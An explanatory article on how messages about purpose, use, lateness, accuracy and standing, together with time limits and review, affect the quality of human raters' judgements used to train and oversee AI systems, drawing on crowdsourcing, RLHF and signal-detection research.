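# How feedback to human raters affects the quality of the judgements used to train and oversee AI systems

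## What raters do, what they are told, and how their accuracy is measured

Many AI systems depend on human judgement, both during training and in use. People label images, compare two answers from a chatbot, or approve what an automated system proposes to do. Anyone who supplies these judgements is a rater, whether paid, volunteer or employed. Feedback to raters is whatever the organisation running the process (the operator) tells them about their own judgements, such as whether an answer was late, counted or discarded, how accurate it was, or where the rater ranks. This feedback can change how much work raters do and how well they do it, but not always in the same direction. In "reinforcement learning from human feedback", by contrast, the feedback goes from the rater to the AI system.

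*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents should handle private information, recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Each rater read the guidelines, worked through one practice example and then judged six items, giving labels, a preference and a written explanation of a minimum length. The interface warned raters about contradictions. It showed an analysis of each item only after the rater had committed to an answer, which the rater could then revise. A language model also scored how specific each explanation was, without the rater seeing this. The researchers reviewed raters the model flagged often and, if they confirmed that a rater's work was poor, deleted all of that rater's submissions.

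The rater might also see messages (the wordings here are invented). Before starting, they might read that their answers will help AI assistants keep secrets. After an item, they might read that their answer has gone into the dataset, that it arrived after the deadline, or that it matched an expert's. At the end, they might read that they did better than 80% of the other raters.

### Labels, comparisons and approvals

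Some judgements have a right answer. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to click on tumour cells in medical images. Every image held 90 cells, so the researchers could count how many each worker found. Developers use labels like these to train or test systems that do the same job.

Often there is no known correct answer against which to check a rater's judgement. Lambert's lecture on training language models, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. In such cases, developers ask raters for a preference comparison, a judgement of which of two outputs is better, and use the comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

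*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early rating process at the AI company Anthropic. Raters chatted with a language model that gave two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest response and marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers collected tens of thousands of these choices and used them to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then trained the chat model to write responses that would score highly. In the last phase, they gave raters newly trained models roughly every week for about five weeks and collected more comparisons.

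The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each response gets a score r, and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Similarly, Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Random clicking pulls the percentages towards 50% and shrinks the gaps, while a habit that many raters share, such as favouring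 the longer answer, is scored as if it were quality.

In an approval, the rater looks at what an AI system has done or proposes to do, and accepts, rejects or corrects it, or raises an alarm. This is an oversight signal, and it may take effect at once, without other people's judgements to dilute a mistake. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, which they take to include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The operator has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say which alarms about unfairness were correct.

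A single session can mix these judgements. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each response on criteria such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the responses side by side. Telling a rater that they were 85% accurate would make sense for the grounding scores but less sense for the comparisons.

### Five things an operator can tell a rater

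An operator can tell a rater about purpose, use, lateness, accuracy or standing. Purpose is what the work is for, and use is what will happen to this particular judgement. The two are easy to confuse, but a rater could know both that a project is for cancer research and that the current batch of labels will be thrown away. Chandler and Kapelner told one group of workers that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells and gave a second group no reason for the work. They gave a third group no reason either, but told them that their labels would not be kept.

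It can be hard to tell raters truthfully whether their answers will be used in AI training. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the rater had chosen the weakest available preference, so an honest "these are about the same" never reached the reward model. Lambert describes commercial data contracts in which buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and nobody can tell a rater in the first week which answers will be kept. What counts as use can also be unclear, because a company may use ratings in a quality report without training anything on them. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a Google spokesperson said that ratings help the company measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

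A message about lateness is feedback only on speed, since a late answer may still be right. It usually comes with a time limit, which can do harm of its own. The Guardian's reporting on people who rate Google's AI, reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), includes a rater whose timer was cut from 30 minutes a task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more.

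Accuracy feedback compares a judgement with an answer that the operator believes to be correct. Feedback on standing compares a rater with other raters, so the top rater in a careless group can still make many mistakes. Chandler and Kapelner mention an experiment in which the economist Iwan Barankay told some image labellers their rank to see whether they would return for more work.

Real messages to raters combine different kinds of information. From "Too late, your answer will not count", raters learn both that they were late and that their answer will not be used. An experiment that used only that wording could not show which of the two they reacted to.

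### What the messages can change

When an operator reports that a message worked, it matters whether the message changed participation, quantity, time spent, accuracy or agreement. Chandler and Kapelner measured several of these separately. They counted workers as taking part only if they had watched the instructional video, passed a quiz and labelled one image. They measured quantity by the number of images labelled and quality by how well workers marked the cells. The message about tumours raised quantity without a significant change in quality, while the message about discarding lowered quality without changing quantity. Counting labelled images alone would have missed that drop in quality.

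Dropout also makes other results harder to interpret. If a discouraging message drives away the least committed raters, those who stay may look more accurate even though nobody has improved. An experiment that compares only those who stay will then overstate the message's benefit.

Time spent is the easiest outcome to misread, since a slow rater may be careful or merely distracted. Very fast answers are more informative. *PrivacyAlign* removed clearly rushed cases, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends reviewing unusually fast annotations, because raters under time pressure may fall back on superficial features of a response. It also suggests paying raters in a way that does not penalize deliberation. Paying by the piece rewards speed, which works against reminders to be careful.

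### Gold questions and agreement

An operator can measure raters' accuracy with gold questions, which are items whose answers the operator already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. Hidden gold only measures accuracy, while visible gold also shows the rater the result, so it is a form of accuracy feedback and can change the accuracy being measured. Repeating gold questions over weeks can show whether a rater's standards are shifting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for this problem.

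Good gold items are hard to make. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve people with teaching experience check an AI system's scores for teaching videos, and secretly replaced some of the scores with wrong ones. Each false score was at least two points from the original on a five-point scale. They still had to discard 8 of the 34 planted errors as invalid, because their screening excluded cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Without this screening, an operator will mark some good raters wrong.

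For preference comparisons, the gold answer is the judgement of the people who designed the task. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with the designers' labels as one way to validate raters' work, and agreement among raters as another. Agreement with the designers measures accuracy only if raters are meant to judge as the designers would. If raters are meant to report what the public likes, one who disagrees with the designers may be giving the developer the information it wants.

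Agreement is how often raters give the same judgement, and the raw percentage can mislead badly. Take two people who each approve 90% of an AI system's actions at random, without reading them. They will agree 82% of the time (both approve in 81% of cases and both reject in 1%). Cohen's kappa, the commonest correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

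Kappa is 0 for those two and 1 for perfect agreement. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert reviewers of AI-assisted social science reached an average pairwise kappa of 0.67. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can be used with many raters, missing answers and graded scales.

People who compare AI answers tend to agree only modestly. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time. If raters choose each side of the screen half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.26. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that the screened contractors whose work was used for training agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks and different pairings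 of people, so they do not show that one workforce was better.

High agreement between raters does not prove that they are accurate. Bai and colleagues found that their workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. If two raters are misled by the same dead link, they agree but are both wrong. A rater who learns to guess what the others will say also raises agreement without judging any better. Low agreement need not mean that raters have made errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that one user wants the detailed answer that another finds too wordy, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that people forced to rate a bare greeting will give a number that reflects no preference.

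### Sensitivity and bias

Approvals need one more distinction. Suppose a rater checks AI outputs and calls each one "good" or "bad". A hit is a bad output that the rater calls bad, and a false alarm is a good output that the rater calls bad. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, assumes that every output gives the rater a noisy impression of how bad it is, and that bad outputs give stronger impressions on average. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. Bias, written c, is where the rater draws the line between "good" and "bad", measured from the midpoint. The formulas are

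d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A negative c means a readiness to say "bad".

Now suppose the operator starts telling the rater about every bad output the rater missed, and the hit rate rises from 80% to 90% while the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 34%. The last two rows below apply those rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad.

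| | Before the messages | After the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 34% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| c | 0 | −0.43 |
| Bad outputs caught | 80 | 90 |
| Good outputs rejected | 180 | 306 |

The rater catches ten more bad outputs but also rejects 126 more good ones, having become stricter without getting better at telling good from bad. That may be worthwhile if a single bad output could kill someone. But the operator should know that the messages only made the rater stricter, since a plain instruction to reject when in doubt might have had the same effect. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it depends on the proportion of bad outputs. It falls from 80% to about 68% in this batch, but would fall only to 78% if half the outputs were bad.

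Knowing whether d′ or c changed also helps in choosing a remedy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models rather than people as overseers, describes two ways a longer record of an AI system's work might make review worse. A convincing record could make errors harder to catch, which lowers d′. Or the record could make the overseer more doubtful, so that it rejects more correct work, which makes c more negative. Better evidence might fix the first problem, while the second may only need a clearer threshold.

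One way around the problem is to ask for graded answers. Dong and colleagues had experts mark how far they agreed with each AI score, then computed the area under the curve, which is the chance that a planted error draws less agreement than a correct score. Guessing gives 0.5. The experts reached 0.77, which is well above guessing but still well short of reliable, and the figure is rough because there were only 26 planted errors in 12 videos. The researchers also tracked whether the experts' revised scores moved towards the planted ones, since a rater can notice an error and still fail to act on it.

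### From simple tasks to judging AI

Much of the evidence on feedback to raters comes from crowd work on simple tasks, such as marking cells and labelling pictures. It carries over to judging AI output only if raters' mistakes have similar causes there. Workers in the tumour experiment found 91% of the cells on average after a three-minute video, so the quality of their labelling probably depended mostly on care. But *DxHF* (2025), which proposes an interface for comparing long AI answers, describes that comparison as cognitively hard and prone to omissions and biases. A message that makes raters try harder will help only to the extent that their mistakes come from lack of effort, rather than from too little time or too little knowledge of a subject such as tax law.

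The working relationship also has to be comparable. Chandler and Kapelner hired strangers for a single job and barred them from returning, and they warn that their results do not easily extend to longer employment. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models. People who do this work every day will eventually find out whether the messages are true. Their responses are hard to study from outside because, according to Lambert, no open model had been released by 2026 with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

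The proportion of bad items also matters when reviewers approve or reject actions. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity cards, changing how often fakes appeared affected how readily people called a card fake, but had no detectable main effect on d′, the measure of their sensitivity. A test batch in which a third of the actions are faulty may therefore measure a reviewer's sensitivity accurately but mislead about how readily that reviewer will say "bad" in live work, where only one action in a thousand might be faulty.

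## Telling raters whether their work will be used

An operator can tell raters in one sentence, without an answer key, whether a judgement will be used. In the main experiments on such messages, people worked with letter puzzles, Lego figures and medical images rather than AI outputs. The messages changed how people worked in all of these experiments, but the results differed on whether the quantity or the accuracy of the work changed.

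### Acknowledged, ignored or shredded

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of adjacent s's on sheets of random letters. Each sheet had ten pairs. Students earned 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each further sheet than for the one before, and they could stop whenever they liked.

The 35 students in the acknowledged group wrote their names on each sheet, and the experimenter looked it over and filed it in a folder. Another 35, the ignored group, wrote no names, and the experimenter put their sheets on a tall pile without looking at them. The experimenter fed each sheet from the remaining 34 straight into a shredder. All the students knew beforehand what would happen to their sheets.

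On average, the acknowledged group completed 9.03 sheets, the ignored group 6.77 and the shredded group 6.34. The reservation wage, the lowest pay at which people would still do another sheet, was 14.85 cents for the acknowledged group, 26.14 cents for the ignored group and 28.29 cents for the shredded group. Almost half of the acknowledged students kept going until the pay reached zero.

The gap between the acknowledged and ignored groups is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the gap between the ignored and shredded groups could easily be (p = 0.24). With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest extra effect of shredding. Still, ignoring the work was enough to cause most of the loss. Crowd workers usually hear nothing after they submit an answer, so an operator who avoids telling them that their work was discarded may already have most of the loss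 that telling them would cause.

The design also gave students a chance to cheat. Nobody checked the sheets in the ignored and shredded groups before paying, so a student could have handed in half-finished work. The shredded group still completed the fewest sheets, although students who cared only about money should have done the most there, since each sheet could take almost no effort. The researchers later checked the surviving sheets and found no cheating in the acknowledged or ignored groups, but they could not check the shredded ones. If some students in that group skipped letters, even the figure of 6.34 sheets overstates the work they did. Finding no cheating also doesn't show that the work was accurate, because an honest student can still overlook pairs, and the paper does not report how often that happened.

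In their second experiment, Ariely and colleagues had forty male Harvard students build Bionicles, Lego figures of 40 pieces each. Students earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, down to a minimum of 2 cents. Half the students saw their finished figures accumulate on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next, and the student then rebuilt it from the same pieces. Students whose figures were left intact built 10.6 on average, compared with 7.2 for the others (p = 0.005). When the researchers paid other people to predict this gap, most got the direction right, but their average estimate was about half the real size, and managers may underestimate it too.

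In the Lego experiment, students who built their first figure quickly also went on to build more when their figures were kept (a correlation of 0.45). When the experimenter dismantled the figures, the correlation was −0.27, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of twenty. If raters behave the same way, treating their work as disposable could lose the extra work that the fastest raters would otherwise do.

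### When workers know their labels will be discarded

Chandler and Kapelner tested the idea on Mechanical Turk and also measured the accuracy of workers who knew their work would be discarded, which had been impossible in the shredder experiment. They hired 2,471 workers, 1,318 from the United States and 1,153 from India, who did not know they were in an experiment. The first image paid 10 cents, and the rate fell by a cent per image until it reached 2 cents. Workers in the discard group were warned that their labels would not be recorded and could leave at that point. Those who stayed had to confirm in a quiz that they had understood.

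| | Told the work helps cancer researchers | Told no purpose | Told the labels will be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within five pixels of centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

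Every row shows a difference in the expected direction, but some of the differences are too small to rely on. After allowing for country, the purpose message raised the share of workers who labelled at least one image by 4.6 percentage points and the share who labelled five or more by 8.5 points. It changed accuracy on the stricter two-pixel measure by only 0.7 points, which could be chance. The discard message lowered that accuracy by 7.2 points. It may also have discouraged some people from starting (4.0 points fewer, p = 0.057), but it had no clear effect on how many labelled five or more. The researchers found no sign that Americans and Indians reacted differently to the discard message.

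The table shows a smaller drop in accuracy, 3.7 points rather than 7.2, probably because it weights every worker equally, while the 7.2 figure weights every image equally. If so, accuracy fell most among the people who labelled many images. The per-image figure matters more to a developer because it measures the drop across all the labels they receive.

Both figures leave out the workers who quit before finishing an image. More people quit in the discard group, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that the quitters would have done worse than those who stayed. If they are right, the message reduced workers' care more than the data show.

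The extra work that the purpose message attracted may not have been very useful either. Accuracy was 14 points lower from a worker's eleventh image onwards than in the first five. By then the pay had fallen to 2 cents, and Chandler and Kapelner suspect that people who continued for so long were working too fast. An operator who uses a purpose message to keep raters working should check the accuracy of the later items before counting the extra work as a gain.

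### A different result with volunteers

In both experiments, telling people outright that their work would be destroyed did not clearly reduce how much work they did, compared with ignoring them or telling them nothing. The benefit of a positive message seems less certain.

Lyons and Zhang (2018), in *Research as Leisure*, ran an experiment on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify material for scientists. They emailed random groups of volunteers an invitation to one of three versions of a project page. The first was neutral, the second stressed the scientific value of the results, and the third stressed how much the volunteers' time was worth to the project. Both messages reduced the number of classifications per contributor but raised their accuracy. When the researchers weighted the classifications by accuracy, the three pages no longer differed significantly. In Chandler and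 Kapelner's experiment, by contrast, the message about purpose led participants to label more images, with no clear change in accuracy.

Lyons and Zhang suggest that results might differ because a message about the value of the work changes effort only if it changes what people believe, and it can raise or lower their opinion of the work. A volunteer who already thinks highly of the science may be disappointed by the full account, while a Mechanical Turk worker marking unexplained "objects of interest" has no such expectations. The messages also changed who took part. The page about volunteers' time drew people who were less active on the site and less likely to have worked in science, so the rise in accuracy may reflect a different mix of people rather than more careful work. The paper is a working draft, and its subjects were unpaid. Even so, it gives good reason not to assume that professional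 raters will produce more labels when told again that AI safety is important.

### Meaning, recognition and checking

Telling raters that their work will be discarded might lower their effort because the work seems pointless, because nobody will appreciate it, or because nobody will notice mistakes. An operator needs to know which reason applies. Raters who want a purpose need an explanation, and raters who want recognition may respond to thanks. But kind words will do little for raters who make less effort because nobody checks their work.

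Chandler and Kapelner's survey counts against the idea that the discarded work felt pointless. On a five-point scale of meaningfulness, workers who were told the task was for cancer research rated it 4.37, those told no purpose rated it 3.54, and those who expected their labels to be discarded rated it 3.44. The last two scores do not differ significantly, yet the two groups' accuracy differed by several points. The researchers suggest that people who do not expect their work to be checked have no incentive to mark cells carefully. But only workers who finished the task took the survey, so it leaves out anyone who found the task pointless and left.

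The Lego experiment, by contrast, shows that futility can matter by itself. The experimenter dealt with both groups in person and kept a visible count of their figures, so the students had similar recognition and scrutiny. The groups differed in whether their figures stayed intact, and this was enough to change how many the students built. Perhaps a sense of purpose mostly affects how long people keep working, while checking mostly affects how careful they are. That would fit the results from Mechanical Turk, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

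The letter-sheet experiment cannot separate the effects of recognition and checking, since the acknowledged students got both when the experimenter examined a sheet with their name on it. Ariely and colleagues therefore suggest that although close supervision can sap motivation, workers may welcome it if they take it as interest in their work. Chandler and Kapelner's purpose message both thanked workers and explained the task, so either part could have produced the extra work.

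A better experiment would vary checking and use independently. One group of raters would be told that a supervisor will read their labels and then delete them, a second that their labels will be used for training unread, a third that their labels will be both read and used, and a fourth that they will be neither. If accuracy rises whenever a supervisor reads the labels, even those to be deleted, then checking improves accuracy, and if it rises whenever the labels are used, then raters care about the result. Thanking a random half of each group would test the effect of recognition. The operator should measure everyone's accuracy with hidden items whose correct answers are known, and keep pay the same throughout. Telling raters that they are training an agent would confound the comparison if they could also watch the agent respond.

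Until someone runs that experiment on AI outputs, operators should be careful about calling a round "practice". Raters who believe a warm-up round will not count may be less accurate in it than they would be in live work. If the operator uses the round to decide whom to hire, it may turn away people who were only saving their effort.

### When a judgement is one of many

Most real judgements have some chance of being used, but no guarantee. Economists who survey people about public projects, such as cleaning up a lake, call a survey consequential if respondents believe their answers might affect a decision they care about. Respondents who think the survey changes nothing lose nothing by answering carelessly or saying whatever sounds good, but seeing even a small chance of influence gives them a reason to answer truthfully, as long as a lie could not get them a better result.

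The argument is weaker for care than for honesty, because care takes effort. Suppose a rater's answer has probability p of deciding an item, careful reading raises the chance of a correct answer by d, and the rater values a correct result at v. The expected benefit of reading carefully is then p × d × v. This benefit shrinks as p does, but the effort stays the same, so a rater with little influence may still answer honestly but no longer read each item to the end.

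Under majority voting, p falls quickly as raters are added. With three raters, one person's vote decides the result only if the other two disagree with each other. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, that happens on 32% of items. With five raters the figure is 15%, and with eleven it is under 3%.

This matters because operators add raters to gain accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. But if sharing the job makes each of the five put in less effort, and their individual accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, their majority is right only 89.6% of the time, no better than three raters at 80%. These figures are calculated from assumptions, and real raters may take pride in their work however little influence they have. An operator could test whether sharing the job lowers accuracy by giving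 the same items to raters who believe they are working alone and to raters who believe four others will also judge each item.

Every comparison that survives filtering has some influence on a reward model's fitted scores, however small, because training does not reduce the comparisons to a majority vote. In other systems, a rating can count towards the result for an item but not towards the rater's own score, so a message telling raters that their rating counts needs to specify what it counts towards.

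### When someone can overrule the judgement

Professional tennis provides evidence from people whose decisions can be corrected. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied what umpires did after 2006, when leading tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that estimates where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm, settles each challenge, and the result is shown to the crowd on a large screen. Broadcasters had used Hawk-Eye before 2006, so the researchers could measure umpires' mistakes in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them.

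Before the change, umpires were wrong on 13.9% of balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. Afterwards, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, adjusted for the difficulty of the calls and the type of match, but that difference could be due to chance. On shots other than serves, the rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, and this drop is less likely to be due to chance.

The direction of the mistakes changed much more clearly. For balls within 20 mm of the line, umpires called 42.8% in before the change and 49% afterwards. Mistakes rose by 8.6 percentage points on balls that landed just out and fell on balls that landed just in. On serves this close to the line, mistakes rose by 7.3 points overall. In signal detection terms, the umpires' bias changed, but Almog and colleagues found little sign of a change in sensitivity, which is how well the umpires saw these closest balls.

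The rules of tennis explain why umpires shifted towards calling balls in. A successful challenge to a wrong "in" call ends the point and gives it to the right player. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which often infuriates one of the players. Wrong "out" calls therefore became the more embarrassing mistake, and umpires made fewer of them without being told to. The full shift took over a year to appear and was significant only in the early rounds, where less experienced officials are more common.

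The same thing could happen to people who approve an AI system's actions. If reviewers get a complaint from an impatient customer when a rejection is overruled, but hear nothing when an approval is overruled, they will learn to approve more. Before setting up an appeal process, the operator should ask which kind of reversal reviewers will find more unpleasant.

Almog and colleagues also built a model of when review encourages care and when it encourages laziness. Give a correct call a value of 1 to the umpire and an uncorrected mistake a value of 0. A mistake that Hawk-Eye overrules is worth 1 − s, where s is the sting of being corrected. If a fraction h of mistakes is overruled, then

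advantage of being right = 1 − h(1 − s).

If being overruled carries no sting and 90% of mistakes are corrected, being right is worth only 0.1 more than being wrong, so the umpire has little reason to be careful. With a sting of 1, review doesn't change how careful the umpire is, and above 1 it makes the umpire more careful. The researchers estimated a sting of 1.37 for wrong "out" calls and 0.90 for wrong "in" calls, though the second estimate can't be distinguished from 1. Players challenged fewer than half of the mistakes of either kind.

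These estimates come from people whose errors appear on a giant screen. When a second rater silently replaces a crowd worker's label, the worker feels no embarrassment, and the model predicts the least effort in that case. The tennis study therefore gives an operator no reason to expect that a hidden second check will keep the first rater careful. Almog and colleagues also mention Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp (2024), who found that inexperienced soccer referees treated real-time feedback as a safety net against a wrong first decision. Another limitation is that the tennis study compares two periods rather than randomly chosen matches, although the pool of umpires and the way tournaments assessed them stayed much the same.

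### Telling the truth about filtered work

Telling all raters that their work will be used would be false for many of them, because operators discard some batches, remove raters who fail checks and have no need to train on the answers to gold questions. An operator may still be tempted to say it if telling people that their work will be discarded makes them careless.

The Mechanical Turk experiment shows that a message can influence raters even when it is false. The images were doctored, so cancer researchers could not have learned anything new from the labels. Workers hired for a single job had little chance of discovering this, but long-term raters who learn that an operator has sent them a false message will also doubt its accurate ones.

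An honest message can describe how answers are selected instead of promising that they will be used: "We check each batch and train on the answers that pass. Last month we used 70% of them." This example is invented, and neither Ariely and colleagues nor Chandler and Kapelner tested a partial chance of use, so their results don't show what effect it would have. But it gives raters a reason to be careful, since careful work is more likely to pass. The message should address pay separately, because a rater who reads that an answer "may not count" could reasonably fear not being paid for it.

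Disclosing a filter can also change the answers. If Anthropic's early raters had known that the researchers dropped their weakest preferences, and had wanted their work to count, they would have had a reason to claim a clear preference when they saw almost no difference. Concealing the rule would avoid that incentive, but raters would then wrongly believe that their honest reports of near-ties were being used. It is better to keep near-ties in the data, or at least to record them and pay for them like any other answer. An operator that would be afraid to tell raters how it filters their work should change the filter before it writes the message.

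## Setting time limits and responding to late answers

Operators often discard answers for being late. They set time limits to keep a project on schedule, to make its cost predictable, or to get a decision to an AI system that is waiting for one. A rule about lateness can have up to four parts. A viewing limit takes the item off the screen after a set time, though the rater can still answer. A deadline ends the time for answering. A lateness message tells the rater that the deadline has passed. A penalty takes away pay or gives the answer less influence on the result.

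A viewing limit reduces the evidence a rater can gather, while a deadline also reduces the time for thinking and clicking. A lateness message comes after the answer, so it can change only later answers. A penalty that raters know about can change how they work from the first item. Most experiments combine several of these measures, so it is hard to tell which one caused a result.

### Why less time usually means less accuracy

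Psychologists call the tendency of faster answers to be less accurate the speed–accuracy trade-off. A simple model shows its usual shape. Suppose that each second gives a rater one more independent piece of evidence, and that every piece is equally good. Sensitivity then grows with the square root of time:

d′ after t seconds = d′ after one second × √t.

If d′ is 1 after one second, an unbiased rater is right 69% of the time at that point, 84% after four seconds, 93% after nine and 98% after sixteen. Under these assumptions, a two-second limit would greatly reduce accuracy, but a fourteen-second limit would reduce it only slightly.

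Long AI answers don't fit this model well, because their evidence is unevenly spread. If the only mistake is in the last paragraph, a rater who runs out of time before reaching it can't catch it. Raters in a hurry also search less and may judge by a few simple cues. This works when the cues are reliable, but raters can notice a chatbot answer's length, tone and layout most quickly, while checking a citation can take minutes.

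In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) measured how a deadline affects people's judgements of news headlines. They showed 760 Americans 32 headlines each, half of them false, and paid 5 pence for every correct judgement. About half the participants had unlimited time. The rest saw a six-second countdown and lost the bonus for any headline they judged late. Accuracy was 72.7% without the deadline and 69.6% with it. Estimated sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17, while bias towards answering "true" or "false" hardly changed. Telling hurried raters to be stricter or more lenient would therefore not restore the lost accuracy.

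Only 2% of the answers in the timed group were late, and the researchers excluded them, so the drop in accuracy came entirely from answers that met the deadline. An operator who looks only at the number of late answers could easily conclude that a time limit is long enough when it is reducing accuracy.

Time pressure may also hurt some judgements more than others. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They were worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones when they had two or four seconds than when they had ten. With two seconds, they judged only 58% of the mismatched pairs correctly, while their accuracy on matching pairs stayed about the same. The difference between the two kinds of pair could be due to chance (p = 0.06). But if hurried reviewers of AI actions also tend to miss problems,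 a tight deadline will let bad actions through.

### Viewing limits and deadlines for images

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) proposed limiting viewing time as a way to pay workers more fairly. Many operators pay a flat rate based on a guess at how long the task takes, and the guess can be badly wrong. Lim and colleagues mention a project that paid 168% more than it would have if it had based pay on workers' actual average time.

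Thirty people recruited on Prolific were asked to identify ten breeds of dog. Everyone studied 50 examples of each breed and had to get at least 27 of 30 practice images right, with no time limit. Each person then labelled 250 images, which disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds depending on the person's group. A rapid series of meaningless images followed each one, to stop people from studying the afterimage. The answer buttons worked only after that series ended, and people could then take as long as they liked to click.

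Freedman, Punjasthitkul and colleagues (2016) tested deadlines instead in *Feedback and Timing in a Crowdsourcing Game*. They had 214 Mechanical Turk workers say whether each of 20 images matched a keyword. The game gave workers two, four or ten seconds per image, or as long as they liked, and told them after each choice whether they were right.

| Experiment | Time allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
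| Lim and colleagues, viewing limit | 0.1 seconds | 88.3% |
| | 1 second | 97.8% |
| | 2.5 seconds | 96.0% |
| Freedman and colleagues, deadline | 2 seconds | 81.0% |
| | 4 seconds | 89.2% |
| | 10 seconds | 96.7% |
| | Unlimited | 96.3% |

As expected, players in the sorting game were less accurate under short deadlines, but they were as accurate with ten seconds as with unlimited time. The paper doesn't include how the game scored an image when time ran out. If it counted a missing answer as wrong, some of the drop in accuracy came from players who knew the answer but were too slow to give it.

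The dog experiment is harder to interpret because no group had unlimited viewing time. Lim and colleagues compared their workers with people in an older project who had labelled frogs, trucks and other broad categories without a time limit. They found no significant difference for the one-second group, but the tasks differed too much to show that a one-second limit is harmless. The figures in the table also count two similar terrier breeds as one. The slightly lower accuracy at 2.5 seconds may be due to chance, since each group had only ten people, though the researchers suggest boredom as the cause.

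Combining several workers' answers improved accuracy but excluded many images. When Lim and colleagues sampled three workers and kept only the images with a two-thirds majority, even the 0.1-second labels were 99.6% correct. But only 161 of the 250 images passed, compared with 212 in the one-second group. The short limit reduced accuracy most when the dog was small in the picture, to 68.8% from 95.0% at one second. An operator who keeps only the labels workers agree on will therefore lose many of the difficult images, unless workers see them again for longer.

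The workers' comments were mixed. Six of the ten people in the 0.1-second group complained that the images went too quickly, but so did three in the 2.5-second group. Four others in the 2.5-second group found it too slow, since they could not answer until the image had gone. Lim and colleagues' conclusion that workers prefer shorter limits is unreliable, because it rests on a mood questionnaire that asked how people generally feel, and because the reported test statistic of 736.96 is impossible for 30 independent people (the maximum would be 29). Their advice to let workers answer before the limit expires has better support.

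Freedman and colleagues also ran an experiment with 150 players in which time did not vary. Some players received accurate feedback on every answer, while others received false feedback 10% or 50% of the time. False feedback made the game seem harder but did not significantly change accuracy. Because the researchers never varied time and feedback together, they could not test whether feedback helps people cope with a deadline.

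### Raters who need different amounts of time

A single limit affects some raters much more than others. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each. The fastest rater took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418. A five-minute limit would have cut off the slowest rater on more than half of the pairs, while giving the fastest almost three times their median time. The researchers kept the fastest rater's answers, partly because they had worked at a steady pace.

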